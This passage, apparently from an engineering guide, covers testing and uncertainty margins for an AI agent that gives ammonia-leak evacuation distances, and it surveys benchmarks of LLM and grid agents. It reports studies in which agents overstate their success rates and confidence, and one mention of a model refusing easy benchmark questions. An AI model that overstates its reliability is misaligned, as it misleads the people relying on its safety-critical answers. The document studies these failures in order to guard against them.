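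When engineers fit a model to data without δ, the parameters shift to compensate for the model's errors. *Inverting Imperfect Model*, a set of slides from a talk, points out that the fitted values are then wrong, and that more data only makes people more confident in them. If engineers used the plume program with the half-width mistake to estimate a leak rate from gas readings, a real leak of 50 g/s would appear as 73 g/s. A thousand more readings would narrow the range around 73 g/s without moving it towards 50 g/s.

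A simple version of the discrepancy term for the ammonia site takes four steps:

1. Collect field trials that resemble the site's likely leaks, and calculate ln(measured / calculated concentration) for each.
2. Treat the average as a bias and correct the program's results for it.
3. Subtract the part of the variance that comes from measurement and input errors in the trials, as in validation.
4. Add the remaining scatter to the other uncertainties.

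Suppose that the remaining scatter is a factor of two, in line with Briggs's rough estimate, and that this is one standard deviation. The natural logarithm of two is 0.69, so the combined uncertainty of the distance is √(0.30² + 0.20² + 0.69²) / 1.94, or 0.403. The bound rises to 89.2 × e^(1.645 × 0.403), or about 173 m.

Monte Carlo gives 175 m. The gap is now larger than the 0.5 m tolerance, so the site should use the longer distance. Doing the linear calculation in metres instead of logarithms would give only 148 m.

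The result depends heavily on what "a factor of two" means, and Briggs didn't specify how often errors of that size occur:

| Share of real concentrations within a factor of two of the calculated ones | 95% bound, linear | 95% bound, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| No model error at all | 121 m | 121 m |
| 95% | 137 m | 137 m |
| 68% (one standard deviation) | 173 m | 175 m |
| 50% | 225 m | 229 m |

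The last row corresponds to an unbiased model that only just meets Chang and Hanna's acceptance limit. The bound also depends on the confidence level. With a scatter of one standard deviation, a bound that the true distance exceeds only once in 1,000 cases would be about 321 m, but only if extreme errors follow the same bell curve as ordinary ones.

This version uses the same scatter everywhere. Kennedy and O'Hagan let the discrepancy vary with the conditions by treating it as a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values are similar under similar conditions. Under conditions far from those of any trial, the estimated correction returns to zero and its uncertainty depends on what the engineers assumed at the start. A discrepancy term fitted to trials with neutral gas therefore can't make the plume formula usable for a cold, dense cloud.

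For slow solvers, *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* follows the same approach and also accounts for the uncertainty caused by the limited number of runs.

### The clear night as a separate case

On a clear night with a 2 m/s wind, the calculated distance is about 355 m, so neither 121 m nor 173 m covers that case. It needs its own row and bounds. The table uses Monte Carlo results and the same relative uncertainties for both cases.

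| Scenario | Calculated distance | 95% bound, input errors only | 95% bound with model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 4 m/s, class D | 89 m | 121 m | 175 m |
| Clear night, 2 m/s, class F | 355 m | 487 m | 712 m |

The plume formula is probably less accurate in light winds at night, so even 712 m may be too short.

Engineers could instead assign a probability to the clear night and combine the two cases, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on that probability. Counting only input errors, a 4 per cent chance of a clear night gives a combined 95 per cent bound of 138 m, and a 10 per cent chance gives 355 m. Using 138 m would leave the crew far too close on every clear night. There is also little need to estimate the probability, because the crew can see whether the sky is clear.

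JCGM advises presenting a result so that its recipient can understand and use it. A crew needs a distance and the condition under which it holds, while the full table can go to the duty engineer. The harness could send: "Stay at least 175 m downwind while the sky is overcast. If it clears after dark, move back to 712 m and ask again." The supervisor's display can show the calculated 90 m for comparison with the printed card. The site's 50 per cent limit on overestimates doesn't apply to this margin.

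### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors, without assuming a bell curve. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe the common "split" version, which uses a set of past cases with known answers. For a one-sided bound on a distance, it works like this:

1. For each of n past cases, divide the true distance by the calculated one.
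2. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Multiply each new distance by the kth ratio.

With 99 past cases, k is 95. If the 95th ratio were 1.9, the ammonia distance would become 170 m. With 19 cases, k is 19, so the method uses the largest ratio. With fewer than 19, it can't give a 95 per cent bound. A bound that fails only once in 1,000 requests needs at least 999 cases.

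The method guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage, however bad the solver is, if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. The new case therefore can't differ systematically from the past ones.

A changing site can easily break this assumption. The new leak may happen on a clear night when all past cases were on overcast days, or after someone has built a wall near the tank, moved the anemometer or updated the language model. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90 per cent of requests come by day and have 99 per cent coverage, coverage at night could be as low as 59 per cent and the average would still be 95 per cent. Calibrating separately for day and night would fix this, but each would need its own past cases.

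Few ammonia sites have even 19 measured releases, so most will have to rely on a discrepancy term from published trials. The method is much better suited to an agent that forecasts line loadings, because the grid operator can measure the true value every hour.

### Why the model's stated confidence is no substitute

Language models are usually overconfident when they give a percentage or a range for how sure they are, although asking the agent for one would be much easier.

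In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities, such as the size of a silver shortage, and to give ranges that would contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the true value 79.1 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5 per cent. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Newer models may do better.

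Asking a language model for a higher confidence level may not make its ranges much more likely to contain the answer. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini rough estimation questions, the answer fell within 63 per cent of its 90 per cent ranges and 64 per cent of its 99 per cent ranges. Conformal prediction brought the share of ranges containing the answer close to the requested levels for the three small models in their main test.

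Agents also overestimate how likely they are to have completed a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same model review each result and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
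| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good results from bad ones. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence and may have helped Gemini and Claude recognise failures, though those differences could be due to chance. Agreement between models was no more reliable. Before any work began, the three models made the same prediction for 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

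The evidence is mixed on whether agents' confidence can be used to rank their answers by reliability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' confidence exceeds their success rate, but treats that confidence as useful for ranking.

Models are overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A harness could reduce this bias by presenting the agent's answer as if a user had written it.

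Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) report in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and can be underconfident on easy ones, so a fixed correction to a model's confidence won't work for every request. Better training may help more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

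But even a perfectly calibrated model would only give the probability that its answer is right, not how far the gas may spread. To turn a 30 per cent error in the leak rate into metres, it would have to do the calculation above, which ordinary code can do more reliably. If tests show that low confidence predicts errors, the harness can use it as one more reason to call the duty engineer, but it should never shorten the margin because the model is confident.

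### Repeating the request

Engineers can measure how much the agent's own choices vary by repeating a request:

1. Record one set of sensor readings, so that the inputs stay the same.
2. Send the request at least 20 times, each time in a new session, and include some rewordings.
3. Compare every tool call and every reported distance.
4. Sort the differences by cause before calculating any statistics.

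The last step matters because many differences are errors rather than random scatter. Suppose 18 of 20 runs give 89 m and the other two use the city coefficients and give 40 m. The average is 84 m with a standard deviation of 15 m, but no run gave 84 m. A wider margin would hide the fault. Engineers should record a 10 per cent failure rate and stop the agent from choosing the coefficients. Only differences between reasonable choices, such as two defensible leak rates for the same fitting, belong in the uncertainty calculation.

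Twenty identical answers are weak evidence that the agent is consistent, since it could still give a different answer almost 14 per cent of the time. They are even weaker evidence that the answer is right. If the agent always uses the program with the half-width mistake, all 20 runs will return 73 m.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated errors in open models. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 random samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

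They also tested a detector that looks for disagreement between samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A different model may help catch self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This is more encouraging than the evidence on models sharing wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, but the standard for a shared error is also stricter here.

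### Agents that built heat-flux models

Agents can also write the uncertainty calculation themselves. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) had agents build neural networks that predict critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a surface effectively. Exceeding it in a nuclear reactor can damage the fuel. The agents used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and worked from about 24,600 measurements.

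The agents had to build a deep ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings. Each network predicts a value and the noise around it. The total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' noise variances + variance of their predicted values

The average noise is called aleatory uncertainty, and more data won't remove it. The disagreement between the networks is called epistemic uncertainty, and it should be largest where there are few measurements. The ensembles did become less certain in such regions, for example with tubes narrower than 6 mm.

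The researchers ran two systems ten times each, one with several agents and one with a single agent. All 20 runs produced a working model, but their accuracy varied:

| Typical error on test data (root mean square, kW/m²) | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | 230.2 | 250.4 | 301.9 |
| Single agent | 234.4 | 251.1 | 293.4 |

The best run of each agent system produced a model that Liu and colleagues describe as on par with one by human experts, which had an error of 228.9. An average run was about 9 per cent worse than the experts' model, and the worst run was 32 per cent worse. An engineer who runs the agent once would probably not get the best result. The ensemble's uncertainty doesn't include this variation between runs, because it is calculated only from differences among networks built within a single run.

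The study also doesn't report how often the measured values fell within the predicted ranges, so it is hard to tell whether those ranges were wide enough. The agents sometimes needed hints from the researchers, who also note that the underlying models may lack the knowledge to build in physical constraints. Networks trained on the same data can all predict the same wrong value if the data contain an error, so a small epistemic uncertainty doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

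## Testing the whole system before release and after every change

Engineers need to test the complete ammonia agent on simulated leaks, from the crew's message to the distance on the display. Even if they have checked the solver, the sensor code and the harness separately, the system can still be dangerous because one part may mishandle what another sends it. The tests should measure how often the agent gives a dangerous answer in normal use and check whether its safeguards work when something breaks.

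### Choosing the cases and their correct answers

A failure rate depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86 per cent on the opposite mix. For the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

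At the ammonia site, engineers can use weather records and maintenance logs to estimate how often each wind speed, sky condition and leak size will occur, then draw cases at random in those proportions. They also have to model how the conditions depend on each other, because drawing the stability class and the time of day separately would produce cases with class F at noon, which can't happen.

A random sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. If 10 per cent of requests come on clear nights, the engineers should add more clear-night cases to the test and then weight them to count for 10 per cent of the overall result.

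Each test case should start from the true conditions, such as a leak of 50 g/s on a clear night with a wind of 2 m/s. The engineers write the crew's message and generate the sensor readings from these conditions, then calculate the correct distance with a separate program so that the result doesn't contain the plume program's errors. In some cases, the correct response should be to ask a question or call the duty engineer instead of giving a distance.

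### Injecting one fault at a time

Real faults are rare, so engineers have to create them. This is called fault injection, and it should cover all five steps of the agent's work:

| Step | Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The crew's message has no leak rate | The harness asks for it |
| Collect the sensor values | The wind reading is eight hours old | The harness withholds it and uses the second anemometer or the fallback distance |
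| Set up the solver | The tool call has the city coefficients | The harness blocks the call |
| Run the solver | The program fails and returns the previous run's distance | The harness rejects the result because its inputs don't match |
| Report the result | The model's draft contains "89 feet" | The harness rejects the draft and inserts the recorded value |

When a test includes two faults at once, engineers can't easily tell which one a safeguard responded to. Once the system passes the single-fault tests, they should add a few combinations that could really occur, such as both anemometers failing because they share a power supply.

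They also need runs without faults, since Kraishan found that agents sometimes report problems in values that are correct. Runs with injected faults don't count towards the failure rate in normal use, because they contain far more faults than real requests do.

### Scoring the steps and the outcome

An agent can make two errors that cancel and still report the correct distance. For example, it reports the correct 89 m if it uses the ten-minute limit of 220 ppm instead of the correct limit of 160 ppm and also overestimates the leak rate at 69 g/s. Engineers should therefore check the result of every step against the true conditions, as well as the final distance against the reference answer.

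The final answers fall into five groups:

| Outcome | Definition | Limit at the ammonia site |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No more than 5% too short or 50% too long | None |
| Dangerous | More than 5% too short, or any calculated distance where the agent should have declined | 1 in 1,000 |
| Too long | More than 50% too long | 1 in 20 |
| Justified referral | The agent calls the duty engineer because an input is missing or invalid | 1 in 10, together with needless referrals |
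| Needless referral | The agent calls the duty engineer although every input is valid | 1 in 10, together with justified referrals |

An average accuracy would not show whether an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time gives a dangerous distance in the other 2 per cent of requests or just refers them needlessly.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer with probability p. The chance that n independent cases produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence when this chance is 5 per cent or less:

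n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system has no failures in n test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it when there are more than 30 patients.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
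|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To show that the agent meets the ammonia site's limit on dangerous answers, the engineers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous answer. In 3,000 cases drawn in realistic proportions, the agent can give up to about 130 distances that are too long and refer up to about 270 requests, and the engineers can still be 95 per cent confident that both rates are within their limits.

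Extra cases for one condition don't reduce the number needed for the others. If nine tenths of requests come under ordinary conditions, those conditions need 2,700 of the 3,000 cases. The other tenth come on clear nights and get 300 cases, which are only enough to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1 per cent of clear-night requests. Raising the number of clear-night cases to 1,000 lowers that bound to 0.3 per cent and brings the total to 3,700. Splitting 3,000 cases equally between the two conditions would instead give a bound of 0.18 per cent on the overall failure rate, which is too high.

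### Why repeated cases count for less

Three thousand runs aren't enough if many of them repeat the same leak. Suppose the engineers run 50 leaks 60 times each, and the agent always fails on 1 per cent of real leaks. The chance that the 50 include none of the leaks it fails on is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. An agent with ten times the permitted failure rate would probably pass all 3,000 runs.

Rewording the crew's message helps, but reworded cases aren't fully independent either. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. They asked each question six times. For the 12 best models, the correlation between failures within a family was 0.09 to 0.20. The formula that reduced nine models to about two independent votes gives the effective number of cases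 here too. For 750 leaks, each described in four ways, it is:

3,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.20) = 1,875

With a correlation of 0.09, it is about 2,360. Exact repeats are probably worth less, because about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got wrong all six times. *Humanity's First Exam* contains no gas leaks, and the site can't measure the correlation between dangerous failures if it has seen none. Counting each distinct leak once is safest.

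An assessor can also calculate cautious bounds without assuming that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives one for an assessor who suspects that the results are correlated.

Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four, and on average these models answered all four correctly on each of four tries in only 85.8 per cent of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4 per cent on a single try but 73.7 per cent on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer a few questions.

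These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Like Pass^k, a strict measure of this kind is also bound to be lower than single-try accuracy. At the ammonia site, engineers could submit 100 of the test leaks 20 times each.

### What one failure does

If one of the 3,000 cases fails, the engineers have to find and correct the cause. Simply running another 3,000 afterward is not enough, because an agent that gets enough attempts will eventually pass by luck.

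Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied when to stop testing the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If there is one failure, the total rises to 6,636, so the number still needed depends on when the failure happened. If the failure was on the 1,000th demand, the corrected software must handle about 5,640 more without failing, so repeating the original 4,603-demand test would be too lenient.

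At the ammonia site's 95 per cent confidence, a failure in case 500 would require about 4,240 further cases without a failure. After a failure in case 2,900, the same rule would require only about 1,840, because it counts the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright's calculation leaves out the possibility that a correction introduces a new fault, which is a serious risk for a language model because a change to its prompt can affect its answers to any request. The site should therefore run at least 3,000 new cases after any correction, and more if the failure came early.

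Littlewood and Wright also point out that a bound on the failure rate doesn't give the chance of getting through a year without a failure. If engineers considered every failure rate equally likely before testing, the chance of no dangerous answer in the next m requests after n clean cases is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean cases, this chance is 99.7 per cent for the next ten requests, a year's worth at the site, and 96.8 per cent for the next hundred.

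### What testing can't show

Testing alone cannot verify much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

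Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of a real program as its programmers removed bugs one by one. They estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few requests and that engineers can test quickly. A system with one request a month and a test time of a tenth of a second could reach the same target in 16 days of testing. The ammonia agent receives about ten requests a year, and at two minutes per run, 3,000 cases take 100 hours. But Butler and Finelli note that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than the run.

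Their argument is even stronger for an agent that many sites use. If 1,000 sites each made ten requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten dangerous distances a year. Reducing that to one in ten years would require a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and testing for that rate would require about 300,000 different leaks with independently calculated answers.

Engineers can reply that testing doesn't have to prove everything. The target for the reactor software was modest because other safeguards, including a simple secondary system without software, could also shut the reactor down. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can accurately analyse a life-critical system's reliability only if they design it for that purpose, with few interacting parts.

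One such safeguard is a minimum distance hard-coded in the harness. For a leak of 50 g/s, the harness could withhold any distance below 65 m, the printed card's value for a wind of 8 m/s. This would stop the 40 m result from the city coefficients and the 59 m result from the wind reading in the wrong unit. It wouldn't stop the 74 m result from the limit in the wrong unit or the 89 m result on a clear night, so the tests could focus on errors like these.

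A more capable check can also reduce the number of cases. Suppose code compares each distance with a table that engineers calculated in advance:

1. The engineers run 368 cases on the agent without the check. If none gives a dangerous distance, the agent's rate is at most 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence.
2. They send 36 dangerous distances through the check. If it stops all of them, it misses at most 10 per cent, again with 97.5 per cent confidence.
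3. With at least 95 per cent confidence, a dangerous distance reaches the crew in at most 1 request in 1,000.

This takes 404 runs instead of about 3,000. However, the 36 distances must come from the kinds of mistakes the agent really makes. If they all come from unit errors, the result is no evidence that the check would catch a wrong stability class.

### Three benchmarks for power-grid agents

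Several research groups have built tests of this kind for electricity grids, where a solver can produce as many reference answers as they need.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the pairs of failures that would overload a 39-bus grid most severely. The grid has 46 connections that can fail, which makes 1,035 pairs. An agent can simulate only 80 pairs before submitting the 20 it considers worst. A hidden evaluator simulates all 1,035, and the agent receives credit for a pair only if it simulated that pair itself.

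GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple script found 52 per cent by trying the most heavily loaded connections first. Another model, Command-R, simulated 13 per cent of the worst pairs but received credit for only 2 per cent, because it usually did not submit its answer. Without a score for each step, the low result would have looked like a failure to find the pairs. Engineers at the ammonia site should likewise compare the agent with a simple alternative, such as the printed card.

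Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, which is the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's supported answers. This is a good measure for safety work, but the pilot counted the worst 52 pairs as dangerous and allowed only 20 in the answer, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62 per cent. The researchers also used a simplified grid model that ignores voltages.

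In *RestoreBench*, Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can repair a grid calculation for which the solver finds no solution. They prepared 46 cases on each of two grids and confirmed that at most ten permitted adjustments would fix each case. For four of the seven models, the table shows how many cases each solved on the 89-bus grid.

| Model | Without solver feedback | One agent with the solver | Three cooperating agents |
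|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

Feedback from the solver helped all four models, but adding more agents helped none of them. DeepSeek often failed because it didn't return its final command in the required format.

Each model had only one attempt per case, and 46 successes out of 46 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent. A case also counted as solved even if some voltages remained outside the normal band. Mansutti and colleagues reported those voltages separately, so a grid operator who read only the success rates could overlook them.

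*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions generated from the solved state of a small eight-bus grid. The models answered 41.3 to 49.3 per cent correctly without a solver and 97.3 to 100 per cent with one. Seven of the eight remaining errors occurred after the solver had run correctly. For example, a model might calculate a line's losses from only one of its ends. In the eighth, the model never called the solver.

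Three models got all 150 questions right. The 3/n rule would put their failure rates below 2 per cent, but the questions came from only 33 templates. If each template counts once, the bound is almost 9 per cent. The reference answers also came from the same solver that the agents used, so an error in the solver would have gone unnoticed.

### Reading gauges from photographs

The agents in these grid tests received their data as text, but a crew might send a photograph of a gauge, and models are less reliable with images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23 per cent. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed on 84 per cent of them.

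Letting a model reason for longer may not help much on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on visual ones. The benchmark includes questions about pointers and charts, but the researchers don't report a separate error rate for gauges.

In 40 per cent of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small in a gauge reading would be hard to catch. If the agent reads a hand-held anemometer as 5 m/s instead of 4, the distance drops from 89 m to about 80 m, which exceeds the site's 5 per cent limit. The reading would pass the range check and could pass the comparison with a second anemometer, which allows a difference of 1.3 m/s.

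The harness should take readings directly from instruments where it can. If a photograph is the only source, a crew member should type in the reading without seeing the agent's reading, and the harness should compare the two. Engineers also need to include photographs with glare, dirt and odd angles in the test cases.

### Retesting after a change

The 3,000 clean cases are evidence only about the system that the engineers tested. Any of these changes reopens the tests:

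| Change | What can go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting or prompt | Any choice the model makes | The full test, with new cases |
| Output format | The model may fail to return a usable answer, or the harness may misread it | The full test, starting with a small batch to catch format errors |
| Solver release | Any distance | Verification of the solver, then every recorded tool call |

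When a new version of the solver is released, the engineers can run all recorded tool calls on both the old and new versions and compare the results. This takes little time because the language model doesn't have to run. If all the results are identical, including any warnings, the model receives the same information as before, so the earlier test results still hold. Otherwise, the engineers have to repeat the full test.

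Changes to the model are harder to predict. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A provider can also replace a model without the site's involvement. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests.

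The site should specify an exact model version wherever the provider allows it, and the harness should stop the agent if the version changes. A provider might not report every change, so the harness could also send 20 fixed test requests a day. If an update made the agent fail on 5 per cent of requests like these, there would be a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in a day. Until the new version passes the full test, the crew can use the printed card and the fallback distances.

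The engineers should keep the old cases and rerun those that once failed, but they can't use the old cases to estimate the new failure rate. If they adjust a prompt until the old cases pass, the prompt may work for few others. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for a similar reason.

### What to log

In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, a log records every tool call, its arguments, what came back and the final submission. To investigate or rerun an answer from the field, engineers at the ammonia site need a little more:

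- the crew's exact words, any photographs, and their reply to the read-back
- every sensor reading, with its unit, instrument and time of measurement, and the results of its checks
- the model's name, exact version and settings, and the full text of its prompt
- everything the model wrote, including drafts that the harness rejected
- every tool call and tool return, with unrounded values and warnings
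- the versions of the solver, the harness, the coefficients and the sensor register
- the message that the crew received, and when they received it

An engineer can rerun the solver from this log but may not be able to reproduce the language model's output, because the model may produce different output the second time or its provider may have withdrawn it. The log therefore has to contain the model's original output.

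Engineers can also use the logs to check whether they tested the right mix of conditions. Suppose they ran 2,700 cases under ordinary conditions and 1,000 on clear nights, and got no dangerous answers. If a year's logs then showed that 40 per cent of requests came on clear nights, instead of the expected 10 per cent, the same tests would only support the claim that the overall failure rate is at most 0.12 per cent. That is above the site's limit, so the engineers would have to run at least 200 more clear-night cases.
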